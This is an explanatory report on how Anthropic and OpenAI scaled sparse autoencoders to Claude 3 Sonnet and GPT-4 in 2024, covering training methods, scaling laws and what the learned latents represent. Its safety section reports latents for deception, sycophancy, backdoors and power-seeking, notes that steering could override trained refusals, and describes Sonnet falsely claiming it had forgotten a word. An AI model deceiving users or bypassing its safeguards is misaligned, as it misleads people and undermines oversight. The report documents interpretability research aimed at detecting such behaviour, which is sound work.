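# How Frontier AI Labs Scaled Sparse Autoencoders to Production Models in 2024

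## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what had been shown before 2024?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very large learned set. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out its internal computations. Nearly all published work before 2024 used small models. In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained much larger SAEs, on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

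### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result back, so the stream accumulates the layers' contributions. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream is 512 numbers long. Most layers also contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units researchers usually call neurons.

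Studying such a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image classifier fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one fires, an observer learns very little about what the network has detected.

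### Two hypotheses about how models store concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and that direction may or may not line up with a single neuron. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses the idea as a formula in terms of features, which here are properties of the input that the model represents. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

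*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the strong claim that all features are directions from the weak claim that some are. The evidence supports the weak claim. The strong claim has counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. Many cases support the weak claim, but they depend on what one counts as a feature. In a small model trained on Othello games, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activations) could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. An SAE can only return directions, so it works as intended to the extent that the features people care about are directions.

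The second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model stores more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more at nearly right angles. Packing features this way causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. There is little interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active at once.

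Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in tiny networks that had to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then recover it. One network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important, at right angles, when the features were active most of the time, but stored more, with some overlap, when the features were sparse. The effect needed a nonlinear step at the output; a purely linear network kept only as many features as it had dimensions. The team thought it very unclear how much would carry over from toy networks on synthetic data to real models.

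Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Anthropic's researchers first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at once, but the neurons still mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that fires for two. That result led the team to stop redesigning models and instead decompose an ordinary model after training.

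### How the autoencoder works

The standard SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list z, whose entries are the activations of the SAE's units, or latents. The decoder gives each latent a direction, multiplies that direction by the latent's activation, and adds everything up to get a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the latents' directions and together form the dictionary. Anthropic's papers call a latent a "feature", which confuses a unit of the autoencoder with the property of the model that it may or may not capture.

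Training needs no labels. It adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this quantity small, averaged over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a chosen constant λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of latents at once, in combinations a person couldn't interpret. The SAE could still lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking their activations and lengthening their directions to compensate. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) by fixing the length of every direction.

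For example, suppose the activation vector has three numbers, x = (4.1, 4.2, 1.4), and the dictionary has eight latents. The encoder gives latent 3 an activation of 5, latent 7 an activation of 2, and each of the other six an activation of 0.

| | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 3 ("French text") | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 5 | (4, 3, 0) |
| Latent 7 ("legal language") | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (0, 1.2, 1.6) |
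| Six other latents | various | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Reconstruction | | | (4, 4.2, 1.6) |

The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in the first entry and 0.2 in the last, a squared error of 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (5 + 2) = 3.5. A third latent pointing exactly along the remaining error could remove it, but would need an activation of about 0.22. That would add 0.11 to the penalty, more than the 0.05 it would remove from the squared error, so training leaves the latent off. The penalty also pushes the activations of the two useful latents somewhat below 5 and 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) lists this shrinkage among the defects of the L1 penalty.

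It is possible to recover eight activations from three numbers, even though there are more unknowns than equations, only because nearly all the activations are zero. This principle has long been known from compressed sensing. More powerful algorithms exist for this task, but Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover information that the language model itself cannot use.

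An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In the example, it would be 2 if every token activated two latents, as this one does. A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both counted a latent as dead if it had not activated over 10 million tokens. Dead latents use computation without adding anything to the dictionary, and they become a serious problem in large SAEs.

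L0 and reconstruction error are easy to measure, but low values do not establish that the latents match anything the model uses. Gao and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could rebuild every vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, and nobody would learn anything from it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also treats the recovery of real structure as a separate question from the training objective. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early test on toy data, the AI safety company Conjecture found that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover the features its researchers had planted. Researchers cannot check a language model's latents this way because they do not know its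 true features in advance.

### The results of 2023

Two groups applied the method to real language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them outside the large labs, worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and each run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

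They evaluated the latents with automated interpretability. GPT-4 read passages on which a latent fired and wrote a description, which GPT-3.5 then used to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, the SAE's latents scored higher than the model's own basis directions, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The lead was large in the early layers, but over the best alternative it had roughly disappeared by layer 4, and it was minimal in the last layer. Individual scores were modest. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and another, supposedly for "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

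Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect the model's output. Removing a latent that fired on apostrophes mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s". But their SAEs lost a good deal of information. When they replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. On MLP layers, the method often produced so many dead latents that the remaining ones no longer outnumbered the neurons.

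In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October 2023, Anthropic studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, roughly the simplest language model that nobody could explain. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and most closely studied one with 4,096 latents. In that dictionary, 168 latents were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million examples.

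One of the paper's authors scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons on how well a single explanation fitted each one, without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a guess, and 12 for latents. Anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. These ratings came from only one person, but Claude's automated scores also favored the latents.

The individual cases are more persuasive. One latent responded mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron resembled it. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and an SAE trained on a second version of the transformer, with a different random initialization, contained a closely matching latent (correlation 0.91). Bricken and colleagues said they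 chose these examples because they were easy to test. They also trained an SAE on a version of the transformer with shuffled weights. That SAE had many latents for single tokens but few others that made sense, which is some evidence that the richer latents in the original reflect what the model learned, not just patterns in the text.

It was harder to determine how much of the layer the dictionary explained. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised prediction loss 21% as much as deleting the layer would have, so the team reported that 79% of the loss was recovered. Their largest dictionary reached 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also divided some latents into several. A single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 latents to 4,096, and more after that. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting,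 and it left open whether a model has a fixed number of features to find.

### Would it work on large models?

Nobody knew whether these results would hold in a commercial model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, trained on one MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters. Because many features are rare, it might also need a substantial part of the language model's own training text. Training the SAE could cost more than training the model had. They had no scaling laws, the fitted curves that predict how results improve with size and computation, to guide how much to increase the dictionary size or the data. They also had no measure of quality that they trusted more than human judgement. Even so, Anthropic's announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, described the next main obstacle as "engineering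 rather than science". But in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) later recalled worrying that the engineering might prove too difficult, or that large models might work differently in some deeper way.

Safety researchers wanted a complete dictionary of a model's features because it could help show that the model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing the model's behaviour cannot show this, because tests cannot cover every situation. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that with a list of all the features, one could try to show that none of those concerned with deception takes part in certain computations. They expected such features to exist, since a model that understands the world has to represent lying. Cunningham and colleagues called this approach "enumerative safety" and described it as an ambitious dream. Anthropic also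 had a nearer aim, to monitor and steer models from the inside, which might need only a few reliable latents. Enumerative safety needs nearly all of them, and dictionaries that lost this much of a tiny model's performance were a long way from providing that.

The first dictionaries for much larger models came out between May and July 2024:

- **21 May:** Anthropic, for Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model.
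- **6 June:** OpenAI, for GPT-4.
- **31 July:** Google DeepMind, with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

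## What did Anthropic train on Claude 3 Sonnet, and what did it find?

Anthropic trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million latents, 256 times as many as the largest SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the year before.

Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using when the paper came out, which had been fine-tuned as an assistant. Anthropic released the model on 4 March 2024 and, according to its *Model deprecations*, retired it on 21 July 2025. Because the model is proprietary, the paper omits its size and the units on some plots, and researchers elsewhere could not repeat the experiments on it.

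### The three dictionaries

All three SAEs decompose the residual stream halfway through the model. In 2023 the team had worked on the neurons of an MLP layer, but the residual stream is a shorter vector, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. The team also expected the middle of the model to hold the most interesting abstract concepts. Using the residual stream also partly addresses what the researchers call cross-layer superposition, in which a large model may spread one feature over several layers so that no single layer contains all of it. The residual stream adds together the pieces from earlier layers, but it lacks any that later layers contribute.

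Anthropic trained the autoencoders on text similar to Sonnet's pretraining data. The training data included no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant, although the fine-tuned model is meant for conversation. A latent that responds sensibly to a picture or a chat has therefore generalised from ordinary text.

The SAEs had the standard design, but the sparsity penalty was new:

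loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its decoder direction. Earlier SAEs fixed every direction at length 1, while the new version lets the lengths vary and penalizes the product of activation and length. An activation of 5 with a direction of length 1 gets the same penalty as an activation of 0.5 with a direction of length 10, so the SAE can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions to compensate. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from April, the team called this its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

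For Sonnet, the team set λ to 5. That value is meaningful only alongside the team's scaling of the activation vectors, which multiplied them all by one constant so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. With this scaling, the same λ has about the same effect in models of different sizes.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Living latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
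| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But the largest dictionary, 32 times the size of the smallest, had only about 11 times as many live latents. Anthropic had not had this problem on smaller models, even with single-digit millions of latents. In April it had reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so it had stopped using special techniques to revive them. On Sonnet, more than a third of the latents were dead in the dictionary with 4 million latents. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the share.

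### Choosing the size and the length of training

A run on this scale is too expensive to repeat until it works, so the team planned it using scaling laws fitted to a series of smaller runs. This method requires a single metric to optimize. The team still had no trusted measure of an SAE's quality, so it used the training loss. In its experience, SAEs with a low loss at λ = 5 tended to have interpretable latents and to do better on other measures, such as L0 and the number of dead latents.

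The cost of training an SAE depends mainly on the number of latents, F, and the number of training steps, T. If everything else stays the same, compute is proportional to their product:

C ∝ F × T

For a given budget, one can therefore train many latents briefly or fewer latents for longer. The number of steps also fixes the amount of data, because the SAE sees each activation vector only once. The team had tried the procedure in April on a four-layer transformer, and then applied it to Sonnet:

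1. They trained SAEs with many combinations of F and T, keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed.
2. For each compute budget, they found the combination with the lowest loss.
3. They fitted curves to these best cases. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best F and the best T each rose approximately as a power law.
4. They then varied the learning rate at several of these best settings. The best rate fell as a power law in compute, and they extended that line to choose rates for the larger runs.

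As the compute budget increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, and for a budget 100 times as large, Anthropic's fits gave a little more than ten times the latents and a little less than ten times the steps. Templeton and colleagues warned that this could change at higher budgets. They used the analysis to set the number of steps for the 34M run, and chose the final learning rate by trying a narrow range around the predicted value.

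As predicted, the larger SAEs reached lower losses. But lower loss did not reliably come with other signs of quality, since the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 65% across these three dictionaries. The scaling law includes the compute used on dead latents, so a run can be a compute-efficient way to lower the loss even if most of its dictionary is unused.

The loss is also insensitive to some things that matter to a person reading the latents. In its April notes, Anthropic described cases where training half as many latents for twice as long changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%, leaving fewer latents to interpret on each token. The team also had to choose λ by judging which values gave useful latents, because losses at different values of λ are not comparable. Scaling laws let the team choose settings for the 34M run without much trial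 and error. The rest of the paper's experiments examine whether the run's latents meant anything, which the scaling laws did not measure.

### How well the latents matched their descriptions

In 2023 the team could check its Arabic latent by counting how often it fired on Arabic characters. That method doesn't work for a concept like neuroscience, which has no fixed set of tokens, so the team asked Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, to rate how well a piece of text matched the proposed description of a latent. The team did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

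When a latent fired strongly, Opus judged the text to be highly consistent with the description. Weak activations were less specific. The bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to pass a part through. Templeton and colleagues suggested that activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or that some examples of a concept might be more central than others. The dictionary might also be imperfect, or other features might interfere. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also covered only four latents, which the team picked because they were easy to interpret.

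This test measures specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent fires. It doesn't measure sensitivity, or whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. A monitor for dangerous behaviour would need both. The team found sensitivity hard to measure and made only a basic check, giving the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every example, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE had been trained only on text.

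Even a plain phrase activates several overlapping latents. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the 34M dictionary were for:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

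The latent that Anthropic studied in the most detail responds to errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function, and on the same mistake in C and Scheme. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, invalid function inputs, array overflows and plainly false assertions, such as 1 being equal to 2. Anthropic concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code, but suspected that many other latents represent errors too.

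Another latent fired on functions that add numbers. It fired on the name of a function called "bar" when "bar" added its inputs, but not when "bar" multiplied them. When "bar" only called a second function, the latent fired only if that second function performed addition. A latent that just recognised a plus sign could not do this. These two cases are much better evidence of abstraction than the four landmarks and topics, because the researchers varied the input to rule out simpler descriptions. They tested only a few of the millions of latents this way.

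### Steering and Golden Gate Claude

A latent can respond reliably to a concept without affecting what the model does, so the team used steering to test for an effect. At every token, it split the residual stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. It then set one latent to a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the unchanged error back, and ran the later layers on the result.

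The team measured steering strength in multiples of a latent's highest activation in the SAE's training data. With the code-error latent at 3 times its maximum, Sonnet invented an error message for a correct program. At −5 times, it was given a program with a misspelling and answered with the result the program would have produced without the mistake. When the researchers also added the prompt symbol that marks a new line of Python, Sonnet rewrote the code correctly, though they noted that this result depended on small details of the prompt. With the addition latent at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, answered 3, and explained that the function returns the sum.

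The researchers usually had to set a latent outside its natural range to get an interesting effect. They suspected that this was because related latents normally fire together, and they were changing only one. Most experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum. At around 100 times, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Even at 5 times the maximum, the model is in a state that it did not reach on the training data. The results are therefore good evidence that the latent's direction is connected to the concept in the later layers, but weaker evidence about the latent's role at ordinary strengths. In an informal comparison, latents worked better than steering directions built from one or two examples.

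The team also tested latents within their natural range, setting them to zero one at a time and measuring the change in the model's prediction. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents that contributed most to the answer "Sacramento" rather than "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like intermediate steps of reasoning. When a second prompt asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

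The same experiment showed that the most active latents are often not the ones with the most effect on the output. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt. Across this prompt and one about a sad character, the correlation between a latent's activation and the effect of removing it was about 0.12. Multiplying each latent's activation by the output's sensitivity to that latent's direction gives an estimate of the effect that takes less compute. This estimate had a correlation of about 0.8 with the measured effect. Templeton and colleagues called the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method mostly found latents for the input words or the output, and none for intermediate steps.

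Anthropic gave the public a chance to try steering a few days after the paper came out. For 24 hours, visitors to its website could talk to a version of Sonnet with the bridge latent turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the page that introduced the demonstration, gives some typical replies:

- Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll.
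- Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.
- Asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably answer that it looked like the bridge.

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison tried Golden Gate Claude on 24 May. He asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

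Anthropic stressed that it had changed only the strength of one latent while the model ran. It had not asked the model to play a part, added hidden instructions to the conversation or trained the model further. It called this "a precise, surgical change", which fairly describes the method but not the results, since the bridge came up in replies to unrelated questions. The demonstration made the causal effect of one latent obvious to anyone who tried it, but left open whether steering could change one behaviour without disturbing others. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which Anthropic published that October, described the Sonnet paper's experiments as qualitative and set out to measure such effects.

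### Random latents against random neurons

The researchers chose all the latents above. They also compared random latents with the model's neurons to get a fairer picture of the whole dictionary.

Anthropic first checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons, since a direction in the residual stream could reflect a single neuron in an earlier layer. The team took a random subset of latents from the 1M dictionary and calculated the correlation of each with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The team also looked at what the best-matching neurons responded to and found almost no resemblance in meaning to the latents.

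To test whether the latents were also easier to understand than the neurons, the team applied its 2023 automated interpretability method, this time with Claude 3 Opus, to 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. On average, the latents scored significantly higher. Opus also rated random latents as more specific than random neurons from the layer just before the SAE. The researchers examined 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves and reached the same conclusion, because the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

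Templeton and colleagues had therefore reproduced the main 2023 result on a production model, using random samples. But neurons are an easy standard to beat, and a latent can score higher than a neuron even if its description is vague or partly wrong.

### What larger dictionaries added

The three dictionaries came from the same layer of the same model, so the team could see what changed with size. The team measured how close two latents were by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Close latents usually had related meanings. The bridge latent was near latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are both in San Francisco, and for the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist destinations in other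 countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

Some of the growth came from feature splitting, which the team had already seen in its one-layer model. The 1M dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, which was replaced by two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary, each for something more specific. Larger dictionaries also contained concepts that the smaller ones lacked. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but none of the closest latents in the 1M dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

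The team then tested how completely the dictionaries covered certain families of concepts. It gave Sonnet a short phrase naming a concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet described each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but the team found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the 34M dictionary, although Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Anthropic thought that the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger, and that finding it with current methods would take much more compute than training the model had.

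Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often its name appeared in the training text. The team measured this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while very rarely mentioned ones almost never did. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of living latents. For the 34M dictionary, which had 12 million living latents, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. After the team adjusted for the number of living latents, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent were nearly the same for all three dictionaries.

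This is probably the most useful quantitative result in the paper, because it predicts how large a dictionary has to be. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with about a billion living latents. If an SAE also needs a certain number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. A dangerous concept could easily be too rare to appear in any dictionary that a lab can afford to train.

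The result has some limits. The SAE's training data closely resembled Sonnet's, so the test cannot separate how often a concept appeared in one from how often it appeared in the other. The counts also came from a simple search for each name, which could not distinguish the element lead from the ordinary word "lead". A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues pointed out, for example, that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

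A later theoretical study explains why frequency should matter. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated the training of an SAE as a problem of dividing N latents among the model's features. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to represent it. If feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, giving it a latent lowers the loss in proportion to pᵢ. The best use of N latents is then to cover the N most common features, in line with what Anthropic found. Suppose also that the frequencies follow a power law:

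pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

The loss from all the features left out is then proportional to N^−α, so the SAE's loss falls as a power law as the dictionary grows. A long tail of increasingly rare features in the model would be enough to produce this power law.

The picture is less favourable if some features need more than one dimension, like the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week. An SAE can go on lowering its loss on a circle by adding latents that each cover a shorter arc. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. If β is greater than α, the number of features that the SAE discovers still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

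N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 4.5 times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs waste latents like this, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a model's features. Their best evidence against it came from artificial data. When a feature varied in strength as well as position, as features in real models seem to, adding more than about two latents per dimension stopped helping the SAEs. Anthropic's coverage test cannot settle the question for Sonnet either, because it counted how many concepts from a list had a latent, not how many of the 12 million live latents only subdivide features the dictionary already had.

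### Latents related to safety

The researchers mostly looked for dangerous latents by writing prompts about a topic and checking which latents were active, because there were millions, too many to read through. Often they used a set of prompts, kept the latents that fired on all of them, and removed those that also fired on unrelated prompts. Automatically written descriptions of the latents made the results quicker to read.

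Anthropic found latents for security flaws and backdoors in code, several kinds of bias, flattery, secrecy and manipulation, seizing power, and biological weapons. Some were surprisingly abstract. The backdoor latent also fired on pictures of hidden cameras, and another fired on descriptions of people biding their time and hiding their strength.

Steering these latents changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replied that the phrase was an old saying, but with the latent for sycophantic praise set to 5 times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the user an unmatched genius. With the latent for unsafe code at the same strength, Sonnet wrote a program with a memory error that it otherwise avoided. Steering could also override refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model.

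One experiment suggested that latents might help reveal when a model is lying. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do while the word is still in the conversation, and the model claimed that it had. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflict was active. When the researchers set that latent to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The researchers had not expected the conflict latent to be relevant, and they saw this as an advantage over linear probes, which can only detect concepts chosen beforehand. But they tested only one prompt, and they already knew that the answer was false. The experiment does not show how often the same latents would be active during other lies or during honest replies.

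The team also examined which latents were active when a user asked Sonnet about itself. One latent for dialogue and assistants fired on a wide range of chats, even though the SAE's training data included no chats of this kind. When the team clamped this latent to −2 times its maximum, Sonnet said that it was a person. Questions like how the model felt activated latents for ghosts and souls, for robots, for people who say they are fine without meaning it, and for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading malicious goals or consciousness into this, since a model might use its concept of harmful AI when it explains that Anthropic trained it to be harmless.

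The researchers were similarly cautious about the whole group of latents. A model that has read countless stories about betrayal and killer robots should be expected to represent those things, and they distinguished knowing about lies from being able to lie, and both from actually lying. Likewise, they said the sycophancy latent showed only that the model could be sycophantic. They wrote that none of the latents had yet been shown to be useful for safety. They thought it more important to learn when these latents are active, for instance while a user is trying to get around the model's safeguards, or in a model deliberately trained to hide harmful behaviour, but they left those experiments for later work.

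## What did OpenAI train on GPT-4, and what do its scaling laws say?

OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text, and published the results 16 days after Anthropic's paper on Sonnet. OpenAI's paper is mainly about how to train and measure very large dictionaries, whereas Anthropic's was mostly about what individual latents meant. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the L1 penalty with a rule that fixes the number of active latents, found a way to keep most latents in use in a very large dictionary, and fitted formulas for how the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows.

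### The set-up

OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 whose residual stream is 768 numbers long. It also trained them on a series of increasingly large models that share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, ending with GPT-4 itself. Several of the paper's experiments used only GPT-2 small, so it is important to check which model a result comes from.

OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAE on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, later than the middle layer Anthropic chose for Sonnet. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end because it should contain many features, but they avoided the very end, where a model specializes in predicting the next token. Early trials on the last layer of GPT-2 small had produced worse results.

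GPT-4 processed the text in contexts of only 64 tokens, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The team acknowledged that this might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. The autoencoder would have had no examples from which to learn a latent for something that only becomes clear over several pages, such as a contradiction between two parts of a contract.

Before training, the researchers subtracted the mean of each activation vector's entries and scaled the vector to length 1, which gives every token equal weight in the loss. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector for the first token in a context is more than ten times as long as the others, so without scaling it would count for far more. They also divided every reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation. All OpenAI reconstruction errors below use this scale, where 0 is perfect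 and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

### How TopK works

OpenAI's SAE has the usual encoder and decoder, but it replaces the ReLU step with a function called TopK:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

For each token, the SAE does the following:

1. It subtracts a learned offset b from the activation vector, and the encoder E computes a score for every latent.
2. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
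3. The decoder D rebuilds the vector from the remaining scores in the usual way and adds b back.

Training then minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², with no sparsity penalty because TopK already keeps only k latents active. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this design in 2013 as the k-sparse autoencoder.

TopK makes experiments simpler because researchers set L0, the number of latents used per token, directly by choosing k. With an L1 penalty, they choose λ and learn the L0 only after training the SAE, so comparing two SAEs at the same L0 means searching for values of λ that produce it.

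TopK also avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Suppose only one latent is active, its direction has length 1, and the feature it represents has true strength g. The loss for an activation z is then

(g − z)² + λz

which is lowest at z = g − λ/2. If λ is 0.5, a feature of strength 5 gets an activation of 4.75, and a feature of strength 2 gets 1.75. Any feature weaker than 0.25 gets no activation at all. The penalty takes the same amount from every activation, so it distorts weak features the most. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant reduction for a toy case.

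Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, the best values were mostly higher than the encoder's, as expected if the penalty had pushed the encoder's activations down. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and went equally in both directions. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between ReLU and TopK, so TopK must also improve the directions or the choice of latents.

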